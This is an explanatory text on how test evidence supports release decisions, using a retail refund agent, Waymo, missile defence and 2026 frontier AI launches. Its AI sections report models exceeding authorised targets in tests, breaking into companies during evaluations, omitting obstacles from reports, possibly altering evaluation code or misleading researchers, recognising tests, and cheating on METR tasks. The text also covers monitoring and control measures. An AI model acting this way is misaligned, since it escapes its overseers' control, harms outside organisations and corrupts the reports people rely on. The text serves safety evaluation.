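A safety case, the structured argument from the attack stage, would have exposed this problem because it has to connect all the evidence to one claim. UL 4600, a proposed standard for automated vehicles, takes this approach. The developer states specific goals and argues from evidence that the vehicle meets them, but the standard doesn't prescribe a design. The overall goal is an "acceptably safe" vehicle, since all transport involves some risk.

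For the refund agent, the main claim might be: "If we release version 14 to all customers with approval above $50, wrong refunds will cost at most $20,000 a month, and no customer will see another's order." It depends on four smaller claims:

- Honest mistakes will cost at most $8,000. The evidence is the replayed requests and the trial with staff.
- Fraud will cost at most $12,000. The evidence is the attack test and the measured time to detect a fraud.
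- The agent can't retrieve another customer's order. The evidence is that the lookup tool returns only orders belonging to the customer who has logged in.
- The results still apply on 15 March. The evidence is the record showing that nobody has changed the agent since the tests.

The second claim is not yet justified, because ten fraudsters could plausibly take $15,000. The third needs evidence from the tool's design, because there could still be up to 100 leaks a month even though 3,000 requests produced none. An engineer can provide much better evidence by inspecting the lookup tool's permissions and trying to get around them.

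Safety cases have weaknesses too. If the main claim depends on four others and each is 95% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true may be only about 80%. The team that writes the argument usually wants the release, so it tends to look for supporting evidence. A reviewer with nothing to gain should therefore look for ways the release could cause harm even if every smaller claim is true. At the retailer, she might notice that none of the claims covers whether the agent misleads customers about their right to return goods.

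### How Waymo decided a car could drive itself

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had to combine many kinds of evidence before it removed the human driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (Webb, Smith and colleagues, 2020) describes the process. Each decision covered a particular version of the driving system, a particular vehicle and use, and specific operating conditions, such as certain streets and times of day. Reviewers followed a set order in going through the evidence, which included tests of the hardware, the car's driving and the company's operations. For driving, Waymo measured whether the car avoided crashes, completed its trips and followed the rules of the road. Executives from safety, engineering and product teams resolved difficult safety questions.

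Waymo combined the ordered review with "careful safety and engineering judgment" instead of converting this evidence into a single score. It approved a system when it found no unreasonable risk. Each test addressed only some of the risks. For example, *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes tests of how the car responds when another road user does something surprising. Good results on those tests would not show that the brakes still work after a part fails.

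Waymo had driven too few miles to base its release decision on mileage alone. By September 2020, its cars had driven more than 20 million miles in self-driving mode, but only 74,000 of them without a driver ready to take over. By the 3/*n* rule, 74,000 miles without a serious crash would show only that such crashes happen less than about once in 25,000 miles. Americans drive roughly 80 to 90 million miles for each road death, so Waymo had to rely on other evidence about rare but severe harm.

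The disadvantage is that an outsider can't easily check a judgement. Webb and colleagues explain what the company considered, but someone else who applied "no unreasonable risk" to the same results might reach a different decision. The executives who resolved safety questions also included product leaders, who had a reason to want the launch.

### Matching the restriction to the open question

If tests leave a question open, a restriction can limit the harm while the organisation finds the answer. The retailer writes down each restriction along with the evidence that would lift it:

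| What the tests left open | Restriction | Evidence that would lift it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether wrong refunds are rarer than 1 per 1,000 | Staff approve refunds above $50 | At most 4 wrong refunds in 10,000 audited requests |
| How much a missed fraud method could cost | One-tenth of customers, chosen at random | A trial in which staff detect planted frauds within a day |
| Whether the agent can handle a new type of gift card | Staff handle those requests | A replay of requests that involve the card |
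| Whether the model would reveal other customers' orders if it could | The lookup tool returns only the customer's own orders | None, because the restriction costs nothing to keep |

Choosing the first customers at random is important because if the retailer starts with its most loyal customers, it will probably lose less money but learn little about fraud. Waymo restricted places as well as people. When it described its collision tests in 2022, its driverless taxi service excluded motorways and parking lots in dense urban areas.

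For the most capable AI models, the right restriction depends on where the harm would come from. If the developer is worried about misuse, it can limit who has access or block certain requests. If the model takes unauthorised actions, limiting access to trusted customers offers much less protection, because even their ordinary requests could trigger such an action. The developer then needs to narrow the model's permissions, isolate it better, or use monitoring that can stop it.

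### Gradual release or more testing

In a gradual rollout, the developer gives the system to a few users first and expands access if the results are good. The argument for doing this instead of more testing is that real use needs no simulation. In OpenAI's replays of past conversations, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated environment and the real product.

Gradual release can also be cheaper than replaying requests. If the refund agent serves one-tenth of customers for a month, it handles 10,000 real requests, which would cost about $130,000 to replay. If its expected benefit is $40,000 a year, like the restricted version's, limiting it to one-tenth of customers for that month gives up about $3,000. Someone would also have to check about 6,000 refunds, which takes 500 hours at five minutes each, but the gradual release would still probably cost much less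 than the replays.

With 10,000 requests, the retailer can allow up to four wrong refunds and still show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 per 1,000. An agent that fails once in 2,000 requests passes this check 44% of the time, compared with 22% under the original plan of 3,000 requests and no failures. These figures hold only if the auditors find every wrong refund. If they find only four in five, an agent exactly at the threshold passes 10% of the time instead of about 3%.

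Opponents of early release object that customers haven't agreed to be test subjects, and that a product is harder to withdraw once people depend on it. Early users may also differ from later ones. A preview for trusted partners is particularly weak evidence about misuse, because it leaves out the people most likely to misuse the system.

Waymo introduced its cars in stages so that it could learn from real roads while limiting the danger. It first drove manually in a new area, then let the system drive with a trained operator who could take control. When the operator intervened, engineers simulated what the car would have done without the intervention. Waymo removed the operator only after deciding that the system was ready for those conditions. In early 2020, only 5% to 10% of the 1,000 to 2,000 weekly rides in its Arizona service had no driver.

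Whether gradual release is acceptable depends largely on how much harm could happen before someone stops it:

harm before stopping = harmful events per day × days until someone stops them × harm per event

Suppose the refund agent is much worse than the tests suggest and wrongly pays 1% of requests. If it serves one-tenth of customers, it makes about 3.3 wrong refunds a day. If each costs $50 and auditors notice the problem within a week, the retailer loses at most about $1,200, which is a reasonable price for the evidence.

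A stopping rule would take effect too late for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because a single event could cause more harm than anyone should accept. A first month without incidents would also be weak evidence of safety, since an attacker might need many months to act. The developer needs stronger evidence before releasing such a model, or else has to withhold it.

Cyberattacks fall in between. A developer can cut off a user who is breaking into computers, but it can't recover data that the user has already stolen and shared. A limited release may be defensible if the developer can detect an attack early, but it is much less defensible if the developer would first hear about the attack from the victim.

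### Release decisions in 2026

Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the risk of misuse. The model completed the UK institute's simulated takeover of a company network in 3 of 10 attempts. Chief executive Dario Amodei later wrote that holding it back from February to June had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a Tech Trenches post critical of the company. In *AI #172*, thezvi reported that the public gained access in June to Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with strong safeguards. This sequence fits a restriction that lasts until the developer can safeguard the capability against misuse.

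That month, the US government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The request came out of discussions with the offices responsible for cybersecurity and for science and technology policy. OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told staff that trusted partners would get the model first, with the government approving access customer by customer. Approving individual customers can reduce misuse, but someone still has to decide what evidence would end the preview.

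OpenAI's next major decision was whether to release GPT-6 Astra, which *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (Horne, 2026) describes as the company's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI released it in September. The published evidence included a test informed by a July incident in which OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Testers gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether the models went beyond their authorised target. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards did so in 48% of cases, compared with 0% for Astra.

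That 0% result is stronger evidence if the testers ran more cases, but it covers only the kind of failure they had learned to look for. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, includes alignment evaluations by two outside groups, UK AISI and Apollo Research. Such evaluations are useful because an outside team may look for different failures.

OpenAI rolled out GPT-6 Astra in stages, but the stages were very close together. It started with a limited set of organisations, but had already announced that all paying ChatGPT users on several plans would get access within days. Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* that the wider rollout to Business and Pro customers began one day later. One day may be enough to notice a crash, but it is too short to learn much about misuse.

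On 28 September, OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model over concerns*. The company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. Stopping the release addressed this problem better than limiting access to trusted customers, which would have done little to prevent unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI made the decision less than four weeks after it launched GPT-6 Astra with its 0% result.

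OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra and a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol, in November, with a *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) dated 17 November. The published comparisons were with GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public. In one test, models tried to exploit recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its JavaScript engine. GPT-6.2 Astra ran code of its choice in 53.5% of attempts, compared with 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad por el riesgo* (2026). In early tests, the new models were also easier to trick into breaking their rules.

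OpenAI responded by tightening restrictions on higher-risk cyber requests, acknowledging that this would block some legitimate security research. At launch, it planned to relax the restrictions only for a small group with separate approval. The restrictions address the risk of misuse but not the models' tendency to leave obstacles out of their reports, which can affect any customer. OpenAI was still investigating the causes of that tendency when it released the models.

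The biological tests of GPT-6.2 Astra raised a different problem, because the evaluators disagreed. As thezvi reads the system card, OpenAI's tests showed very little progress, while of two outside groups, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found improvements in some areas and declines in others. The developer should give more weight to the strongest valid result instead of averaging them, because, as in the first stage, a success is stronger evidence about a dangerous ability than a failure. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor did, which is another reason to distrust the low scores.

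About two weeks after the release, a new result from the UK institute became public. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that the model succeeded in all 12 attempts at a simulated attack called Zero Energy, in which it had to obtain an administrator's encrypted password. We can therefore be 95% confident that its success rate under the test's conditions is at least 78%. But the testers had switched off the safeguards, and nobody was defending the network, so the result doesn't show how much damage a user could do with the public version.

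It probably wouldn't have changed OpenAI's classification of the model either, because OpenAI had already placed the model at Critical, the highest level in its framework. Further tests of raw cyber ability can now change the release decision only if OpenAI adds another level, as thezvi suggests, or sets different safeguards for different degrees of Critical capability. Tests of the safeguards are more likely to affect the decision.

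In November, Anthropic also paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect harmful requests. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers did not yet meet the standard the company thought more capable models required. The delay was tied to a specific fix, but an outsider would need to know that standard to judge when the fix is complete.

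### Decisions before training, testing and internal use

A release decision cannot prevent harm that a model causes during testing. In 2026, several companies found that models had reached real systems during tests. KTVU lists the Hugging Face break-in along with incidents at other developers. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and found that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta said that a misconfigured test had let its Muse model access the internet, where it hacked another company. Google's Gemini broke into three companies during a cybersecurity test in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

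Even rare failures like these can happen because developers run so many tests. If each of Anthropic's three breaches came from a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000. A trial of 3,000 runs would have had a 94% chance of missing a failure that rare. Before starting a large cyber test, a developer should therefore check the isolation directly, for example by running a simple program that tries to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. Similarly, before its first stage, the retailer can send a test refund to its own bank account and confirm that no money arrives.

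A company also needs evidence before it uses a model internally. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, as quoted by thezvi, describes how a model working on AI research could alter evaluation code or give researchers misleading accounts of experiments. The errors might look like ordinary work and survive review. A bad decision about internal use could therefore corrupt the evidence for later release decisions. According to Infobae, before OpenAI expanded its use of GPT-6.2 Astra for internal coding, it evaluated the model's behaviour, isolated its research environments better, and built a central system that can monitor and stop the model's tasks. Anthropic also limited its internal use of a frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

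Anthropic made a decision even earlier in the process when it announced on 30 November that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) gives Amodei's reasons as improving "the security guarding its model weights and the quality of its alignment". Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also planned to move more than 100 technical employees to safety-related work. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company would extend the delay if progress by January was unsatisfactory.

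Nobody can test a model before it exists, so evidence for this decision has to come from earlier models and from the developer's own defences. For example, outside security experts could try to steal a decoy copy of the weights, and researchers could check whether the company's monitors catch planted misbehaviour. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 problems in a review of its internal security, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. That figure is evidence of work done, but it doesn't measure how many serious weaknesses remain.

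Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't verify the delay because they never saw the original schedule, and that Anthropic decides for itself when its security and alignment are good enough. The same post concedes that Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock-market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The delay is therefore probably real, but Anthropic still decides when it ends. It could partly answer that objection by stating its criteria for ending the delay and letting outside evaluators report whether it has met them. It already hosts such evaluators, including METR, with access similar to an employee's.

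Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic also announced a 14-day wait before it uses newly trained models to research future ones. Safety and security research is exempt. A wait can improve the decision only if testers use the time to look for findings that would extend the wait. Fourteen days is enough to run many existing tests, since an attempt at Zero Energy took GPT-6.2 Astra 15 hours on average. But the institute's team needed five months to build that simulation, so the developer has to prepare its tests before training ends.

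Amodei presents these measures as experiments and wants legislation to go further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". According to Diario TI's summary of his proposals, companies would assess risks before release and whenever they begin training a frontier model or using it internally. Regulators could block any of these steps if the risk was unacceptable. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help develop its successors. The proposals don't set specific capability thresholds, so regulators would still have to decide which test results justify a block.

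### Releasing the refund agent

On 15 March, the head of operations releases version 14 to one-tenth of customers, chosen at random, and staff approve every refund above $50. Under the decision table, she could have released it to all customers with the same approval rule. She starts smaller because wrong refunds and an undiscovered fraud could together cost $23,000 a month with all customers, compared with about $2,300 with one-tenth of them. She records this reason with the decision.

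She sends every request back to staff if any of the following happens during the first month:

- Wrong refunds cost more than $2,000, which is one-tenth of the monthly budget.
- The agent reveals another customer's order, even once.
- Anyone finds a repeatable way to obtain a wrong refund.
- The vendor updates the model, or the retailer changes a tool or the refund policy, before testers have repeated the affected tests.

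Auditors can check for these conditions every day, because the checks can only stop the release. The decision to expand it comes only at the end of the month. If the system refuses more than 2% of valid requests, the head of operations reviews the release but doesn't have to stop it.

Before expanding to all customers, the retailer has to detect fraud in one day instead of three. Ten fraudsters could then take about $5,000 before staff stopped them, and the total loss of $13,000 would be within budget. The retailer starts matching refunds with returned parcels every day, then plants fraudulent claims to see whether staff notice them in time.

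Removing human approval requires more evidence. The auditors must find at most four wrong refunds in the month's 10,000 requests, counting the ones that staff caught, because staff would no longer catch them. Testers also need to attack the version without approval. Even if it passes, ten people copying a new fraud could use up the monthly budget in a day, so the retailer would need another safeguard before removing approval, such as a lower limit for new accounts.

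The attack result expires on 11 June, 90 days after the testers finished. If the head of operations has no new result by then, every refund needs staff approval until she has one.

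## How a whole test plan fails to inform the decision

The head of operations could use her results because they arrived before 15 March, described the version she was about to release, and matched a row of the decision table. A plan can contain competent tests and still give the decision maker nothing useful. The US national missile defence programme is a well-documented example because government auditors, the Pentagon's test office and outside physicists examined it for years.

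### The missile defence tests

The system is meant to stop a small number of long-range missiles. Satellites detect a launch, radars track the warhead, and a ground-based rocket carries a "kill vehicle" into space, where the vehicle destroys the warhead by steering into it. An attacker can release decoys, such as balloons, alongside the warhead, so the kill vehicle also has to pick out the warhead.

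The Clinton administration scheduled its decision on deploying a national missile defence system for 2000. Gronlund and colleagues point out that this was after only three development tests and years before any operational tests. In operational tests, soldiers would run near-final equipment without knowing exactly when the mock attack would come. *The Technical Feasibility of National Missile Defense Systems* (Cirincione, 2000) quotes a 1997 warning from government auditors that "only a limited amount of flight test data" would exist by the decision date. By comparison, Safeguard, an earlier American missile defence system, had 111 flight tests.

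The programme did have written criteria, which the Pentagon's test office set out in an internal report excerpted in the Arms Control Association's *August 2000 Pentagon Report on NMD Technology*. The system needed two hits, at least one of them in a test of all the main parts working together. A single hit was enough to award construction contracts, but not to start construction.

Three intercept tests took place before the Pentagon's review, so in practice the system had to hit at least two targets out of three. A system that hits 30% of its targets would have about a 22% chance of meeting that requirement, and one that hits 80% would have about a 10% chance of failing it.

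The kill vehicle hit the warhead once, in October 1999, and luck played a part. It was pointing the wrong way and at first couldn't find the warhead. It found the large, bright balloon meant as a decoy, and the warhead happened to be close by. The test office first wrote that it was unsure whether the kill vehicle would have hit without the balloon, but later wrote that it probably would have. In January 2000 a blocked cooling line disabled the sensors and the kill vehicle missed. In July it never separated from its booster rocket.

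Several reviewers had already questioned what could be decided in 2000. In November 1999, a panel under retired general Larry Welch recommended treating the decision as one about "feasibility" instead of "readiness", according to the Arms Control Association's *Text of the "Welch Report"*. Boese's *Missile Defense Program Under Excessive Pressure, Pentagon Report Says* reports that Philip Coyle, the Pentagon's test director, called it an "artificial decision point" in February 2000. By June, the National Missile Defense Independent Review Team (2000) also described the review as a feasibility assessment, with decisions to follow on buying equipment in 2001 and deploying interceptors in 2003.

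This was a sensible change, because one hit is decent evidence that a collision in space is feasible but very little evidence that a finished system would be ready to defend a country.

### What the tests left out

A fourth test, in July 2001, produced a second hit. All four used the same trajectories, intercept point and time of day. Gronlund and colleagues list how the tests differed from a real attack:

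| Condition | In the tests | In a real attack |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor's top speed | 2.2 km per second, with a stand-in booster | 7 to 8 km per second planned |
| Speed at which interceptor and warhead approach each other | 7.4 km per second | Up to nearly twice that |
| Early data on the warhead's position | From a transmitter on the warhead | From the system's own radars |
| Decoys | One balloon, much brighter than the warhead | Probably similar to the warhead |
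| Advance knowledge of each object's appearance | Detailed | Probably little |

Each of these differences made the task easier. Doubling the approach speed halves the time the kill vehicle has to steer after detecting its target. In the July 2001 test, the transmitter let the defence predict the collision point to within about 400 metres, so the kill vehicle needed only small corrections.

Advance knowledge of the decoy may have mattered most. When the decoy balloon failed to inflate properly in the July 2000 test, the programme's director said at the time that this presented "a problem for the system that we didn't expect". The decoy had become harder to recognise only because it no longer matched its description.

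The programme had reasons for some of these limits. The intended booster was late, and a low intercept point reduced debris in space. Engineers planned to cover other conditions with simulations, but the test office found one simulation too immature to give reliable estimates and another behind schedule. The review team warned that confidence in the system depended "to an unprecedented degree" on such simulations, whose reliability was limited by the few flights used to check them.

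The system's purpose was also unsettled. Of the 13 attack scenarios that guided its design, only four involved states such as North Korea. The rest were accidental or unauthorised launches by established nuclear powers, whose missiles could carry much better decoys. By 2000, officials were describing North Korea as the main threat. Testers couldn't judge whether the test decoys were realistic enough until someone decided which country's decoys they should represent.

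### What two presidents decided

On 1 September 2000, Clinton announced in *Remarks at Georgetown University* (2000) that he would not authorise deployment. He said he lacked "enough confidence in the technology and the operational effectiveness" of the system, and noted that only 3 of 19 planned intercept tests had taken place. He also wanted more time to consult Russia and American allies.

Clinton's experts expected the system to be ready in 2006 or 2007 whether construction began immediately or the next president approved it a year later. When postponing a decision does so little harm, even a modest test is worth waiting for. Clinton's standard for the future was less useful. He said the country shouldn't go ahead without "absolute confidence that the system will work", but no number of tests can provide that, so a programme held to this standard would never finish testing.

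By December 2002 the system had hit five targets in eight attempts. The latest, on 11 December, failed because the kill vehicle again didn't separate from its booster. Six days later, Bush ordered the Pentagon to field a first set of defences in 2004 and 2005, calling them "modest" and a starting point for later improvements (Bush, 2002, *Statement Announcing a National Missile Defense Initiative*). Arms Control Today's *Bush to Deploy 'Modest' Missile Defense in 2004* reports that the plan included up to 20 ground-based interceptors against long-range missiles. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told reporters, "I wouldn't want to oversell it."

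Grego, Lewis and Wright (2016) write in *Shielded from Oversight* that the administration exempted the programme from the Pentagon's usual rules for developing weapons. Those rules set performance requirements and the tests a system must pass before it counts as operational. The exemption let the Missile Defense Agency, which built the system, set its own requirements and review its own performance.

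In the next two intercept tests, in December 2004 and February 2005, the interceptor never left its silo. The Union of Concerned Scientists, which published Grego and colleagues' report, lists every test through 2015 in an appendix. By its count, three of the nine tests after the 2002 decision succeeded. The ranges below treat the tests in each row as repeated trials of one system, which is a generous assumption because the equipment kept changing.

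| Tests | Hits | Hit rates consistent with the result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| Before Clinton's decision | 1 of 3 | 1% to 91% |
| By July 2001 | 2 of 4 | 7% to 93% |
| Before Bush's decision | 5 of 8 | 24% to 91% |
| After Bush's decision, to the end of 2015 | 3 of 9 | 7% to 70% |

A dozen years after the decision to deploy, the flight tests were still consistent with a hit rate anywhere from poor to fairly good, even under favourable conditions. The later tests don't prove that the system got worse, since the last two ranges overlap heavily. At a 2009 hearing, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *The Future of Missile Defense Testing* (2010), the chair noted that the test office had said for the third year running that flight tests "will not support a high level of confidence" in the system.

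### The case for deploying early

Supporters of the programme reply that critics misunderstand what early tests are for. A US State Department paper, *Missile Defense Testing and Development*, argues that engineers should start with simple conditions because a failure in a complicated test may have too many possible causes to trace. It cites the Wright brothers, who tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel before building another glider. It also argues that a system covering eight time zones can't be tested realistically until someone builds it.

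The same paper and Dodge (2013), in *Missile Defenses*, cite Polaris, the first American ballistic missile launched from submarines. Dodge reports that 12 of its 17 tests failed within about a year, yet the navy deployed it and later missiles used its technology. According to the State Department, factories had built missiles for the first submarine before the first successful demonstration of the final design. Dodge adds that people learn little from a test engineered to succeed, and that even a miss can show that other parts worked.

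The argument for starting simply is right, and the refund agent's first stage follows it. Gronlund and colleagues accept much of it, describing several of the artificial conditions as reasonable for an early programme, but they object to treating success under those conditions as evidence that the system was ready. The State Department's own argument supports their objection, because if failures in development tests are weak evidence about the finished system, successes in those tests are too.

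Polaris is weaker support. It is one programme, chosen because it turned out well, whereas Coyle, quoted by the Arms Control Association, wrote in 2000 that pressure to meet an artificial decision date had hurt "virtually every troubled DoD development program". The tests also measured different things. Flying the planned distance was most of what a Polaris missile had to do, but a kill vehicle also had to hit its target when an opponent was trying to fool it, and a test with one conspicuous balloon beside the warhead did not measure that.

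Deploying in 2002 could still have been reasonable. A president might have argued that an enemy missile could arrive before anyone knew how well the system worked, and that some chance of stopping it was better than none. If each interceptor hits 30% of the time and the misses are unrelated, firing four gives a 76% chance of at least one hit, but if the same decoy would divert all four, firing four is no better than firing one. Someone who accepts the president's argument needs very little from the tests, and can honestly deploy even after an interceptor misses in one.

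The claim that a defence is "better than none" also needs an argument. Grego and colleagues put the programme's cost at $40 billion by 2016 and warn that leaders who overrate a defence may take greater risks in foreign policy. People who decide to deploy a system under uncertainty should therefore state what would make them reverse the decision or stop expanding the deployment.

Claiming that the tests have settled the matter requires much stronger evidence than a more limited claim does, but officials and politicians often moved from one to the other. After a missile defense interceptor hit its target in July 2001, Senator Trent Lott said, "They hit a bullet with a bullet, and it does work." The interceptor had hit its target, but whether the system worked depended on decoys, speeds and surprises that no test had included.

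Testing did sometimes guide the programme. After a new type of kill vehicle missed in December 2010, the agency suspended deliveries and resumed them only after a hit in June 2014. The missile defence case would have been much less troubling if more of the other tests had been tied to an action, as that one was.

### Results arrive after the decision

The programme originally planned its fourth intercept test for before the 2000 review, but the test took place in July 2001, ten months after Clinton had decided. Planners could have predicted the delay, because the test office estimated that the schedule was slipping by 20 months every three years. The signs of this problem are tests due just before the decision and a history of tests running late.

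AI developers face the same risk when outside evaluators finish after a launch. However, publication after launch does not necessarily mean that the developer lacked the results beforehand. UK AISI published findings on GPT-6 Astra after OpenAI had begun rolling the model out, but the system card that OpenAI published with the model already included an alignment evaluation by UK AISI. OpenAI therefore had at least some of the institute's results by launch day, and it got the fuller account before the public did.

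To judge whether an outside test could have affected a release, a reader needs to know when the developer received each finding. Developers could publish those dates, along with what they changed in response. Without the dates, outsiders can't tell whether a finding came too late or the developer received it in time and decided to accept it.

Planners can fix this by calculating the last useful date for each result, which is the decision date minus the time needed to check the result and act on it. If a test slips past that date, decision-makers can either postpone the decision or limit the release to what the remaining evidence supports. The Pentagon moved its review from June to August 2000 so that it could consider the result of the third intercept test.

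In the refund agent's plan, the attack test ends on 13 March, two days before the decision. That is enough time to hold the release, but not to repair the agent and test it again. If the marketing team plans to announce the agent on 10 March, two days may not be enough to hold the release either.

### The thing tested is not the thing released

The first ten missile defence intercept tests used prototypes. The Pentagon began installing production interceptors in 2004 but did not test one against a target until September 2006. A newer kill vehicle then missed in its first two tests. In the second, vibration from its thrusters disrupted a guidance part that earlier versions didn't have, so testing those versions could not have revealed the flaw.

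Combining the records of different products can hide the same problem. At the 2009 hearing, Representative Michael Turner cited 37 hits in 47 tests since 2001, nearly 80%. Those tests covered several kinds of missile defence, including shorter-range ones with better records. The long-range system hit six or seven times in 10 attempts over that period, depending on how one scores a disputed test.

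A released AI model can differ from the tested one by a few weeks of further training. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview failed a UK AISI simulation that a later version with the same name could finish. A developer that tested the early version and released the later one would have had test results for a less capable model. Changes to the system around the model matter too, such as when an engineer gives it a new tool or removes a filter to reduce complaints.

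The warning sign is a report that gives a product's name but not its version, settings and safeguards. The tester should record all three with each result, and someone should compare them with the release candidate on the day of the decision. Some differences don't require repeating the tests. If the retailer corrects a spelling mistake in the agent's greeting, the reliability result almost certainly still holds, but if it switches to a newer model, it has to repeat all three stages.

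### The conditions omit the hard part

The Patriot missile, a defence against shorter-range weapons, shows the harm a missing condition can cause. Its designers assumed that crews would run it for a few hours at a time. In the 1991 Gulf War they ran it for days, and a small timing error in its software kept growing because nobody restarted the computer. On 25 February a Patriot battery missed an Iraqi missile, which hit a barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 Americans. The software correction arrived the next day, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Fallacy of Proven and Adaptable Defenses*.

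Some of the conditions that defeated Patriot were already known. Iraqi missiles tended to break apart in flight, which filled the radar with false targets. Cirincione reports that observers had seen this during the Iran–Iraq war, but that no test of the system included it. Planners can look for similar gaps in a test plan by asking the people who will operate the system what usually goes wrong, then checking whether any test includes it.

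In AI testing, the hard part is often an opponent who adapts. In CAISI's hijacking tests, attacks written for a specific model succeeded far more often than known attacks, so a plan limited to known attacks would have precisely estimated only the lower success rate. The hard part can also be the model, if it recognises a test and behaves better than it would in use.

Leaving a condition out of a test can make a system look either safer or more dangerous than it is. UK AISI's simulated company network had no defenders watching it, so the test may have overstated how dangerous a model's hacking would be to an alert company. The planner should write down which way each missing condition probably pushes the result, because a false alarm about hacking may delay a useful product, while wrongly passing a system that can be hijacked exposes customers.

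The Pentagon's test office proposed a good remedy, a "pop quiz" in which the defence would face several decoys built to resemble the warhead, without detailed advance information about any of them. The office's report made 50 recommendations, and GAO's *Missile Defense* (2004) found that the agency was acting on most of them. Grego and colleagues later recommended that a team outside the agency choose the targets and conditions, since a builder has little reason to pick those most likely to expose its system's weaknesses.

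The retailer can run its own surprise test at low cost. Someone from the returns desk writes down 50 of the most awkward requests she remembers, and the engineers see them only after the agent has answered. She should also ask for a long silent run without restarts, because the agent will work that way after release.

### The results fit either answer

Two hits in four attempts are consistent with both a system that nearly always misses and one that nearly always hits. In 2001, supporters and opponents could both cite the record accurately. When a test leaves both sides of a disagreement feeling equally confirmed, it was probably too small or measured the wrong thing.

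The Union of Concerned Scientists estimates that establishing the system's reliability would take dozens of flights, and Dodge puts the price of each at up to $300 million. Showing with 95% confidence that the hit rate is at least 50% takes five hits in a row. Showing that it is at least 90% takes 29 in a row, which would cost up to $8.7 billion. A planner who does this calculation first can decide which claim is worth paying for. Five consecutive hits at realistic speeds and against realistic decoys would have been more informative than 29 repeats of the easy test.

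Some of the misses were uninformative for another reason. If a kill vehicle never leaves its booster, the test gives no evidence about whether it can recognise a decoy. The programme paid for a full interception test but learned only about a faulty connection. Cheaper ground tests can't catch every such fault, but they should come first, for the same reason that the retailer checks the agent's date format before starting a $40,000 reliability test.

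The AI case is the laboratory trial with novices, whose result was compatible both with AI not helping them and with AI doubling their success.

To prevent this, the planner invents results before collecting any. The retailer's replay of 3,000 requests is a good candidate:

| Wrong refunds in 3,000 requests | Highest rate consistent with the result (95% confidence) | Release still possible |
|---|---|---|
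| 0 | 1.0 per 1,000 | Full |
| 1 | 1.6 per 1,000 | With approval above $50 |
| 6 | 3.9 per 1,000 | With approval above $50 |
| 7 | 4.4 per 1,000 | None |

This test can lead to any of the three outcomes, so it is large enough to be useful. A replay of 500 requests would be too small. Even if it produced no wrong refunds, the true rate could still be as high as 6 per 1,000, so the retailer would hold the agent whatever the result. If the retailer could run only 500 requests, it should look for a different kind of evidence or consider a smaller release that needs less evidence.

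### The criteria come after the results

Officials described a test of Brilliant Pebbles, an earlier missile defence project to develop a space-based interceptor, as a "90-percent success". Government auditors found that the officials had reached this figure by lowering the original goals to match what the interceptor had managed. The interceptor had not fully met any of its four original goals and had failed to detect its target. Cirincione recounts that the project moved on to its next phase anyway.

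A less obvious case came in September 2006, when the interceptor struck the warhead a glancing blow and the agency's director called the test "a total success". More than five years later, the Pentagon's test director told Congress that the blow would not have destroyed the warhead. The agency still counts the test as a success, partly on the grounds that interception wasn't a primary objective.

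That may have been a fair way to grade the flight, but it is a poor way to measure how often the system destroys warheads. The scoring of this one flight determines whether the success rate through 2015 is above or below half. The agency counts 9 successes in 17 tests, or 53%, and the Union of Concerned Scientists counts 8, or 47%.

In AI testing, the choice of scoring rule can matter far more. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model completes in half of its attempts. The estimate was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated.

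Suppose a developer had promised extra safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, about a working week. The model would not need them at 11.3 hours but would at 71 or 270. If the promise didn't cover cheating, whoever picks the scoring rule after seeing these figures also decides whether the safeguards are required, and can do so in good faith.

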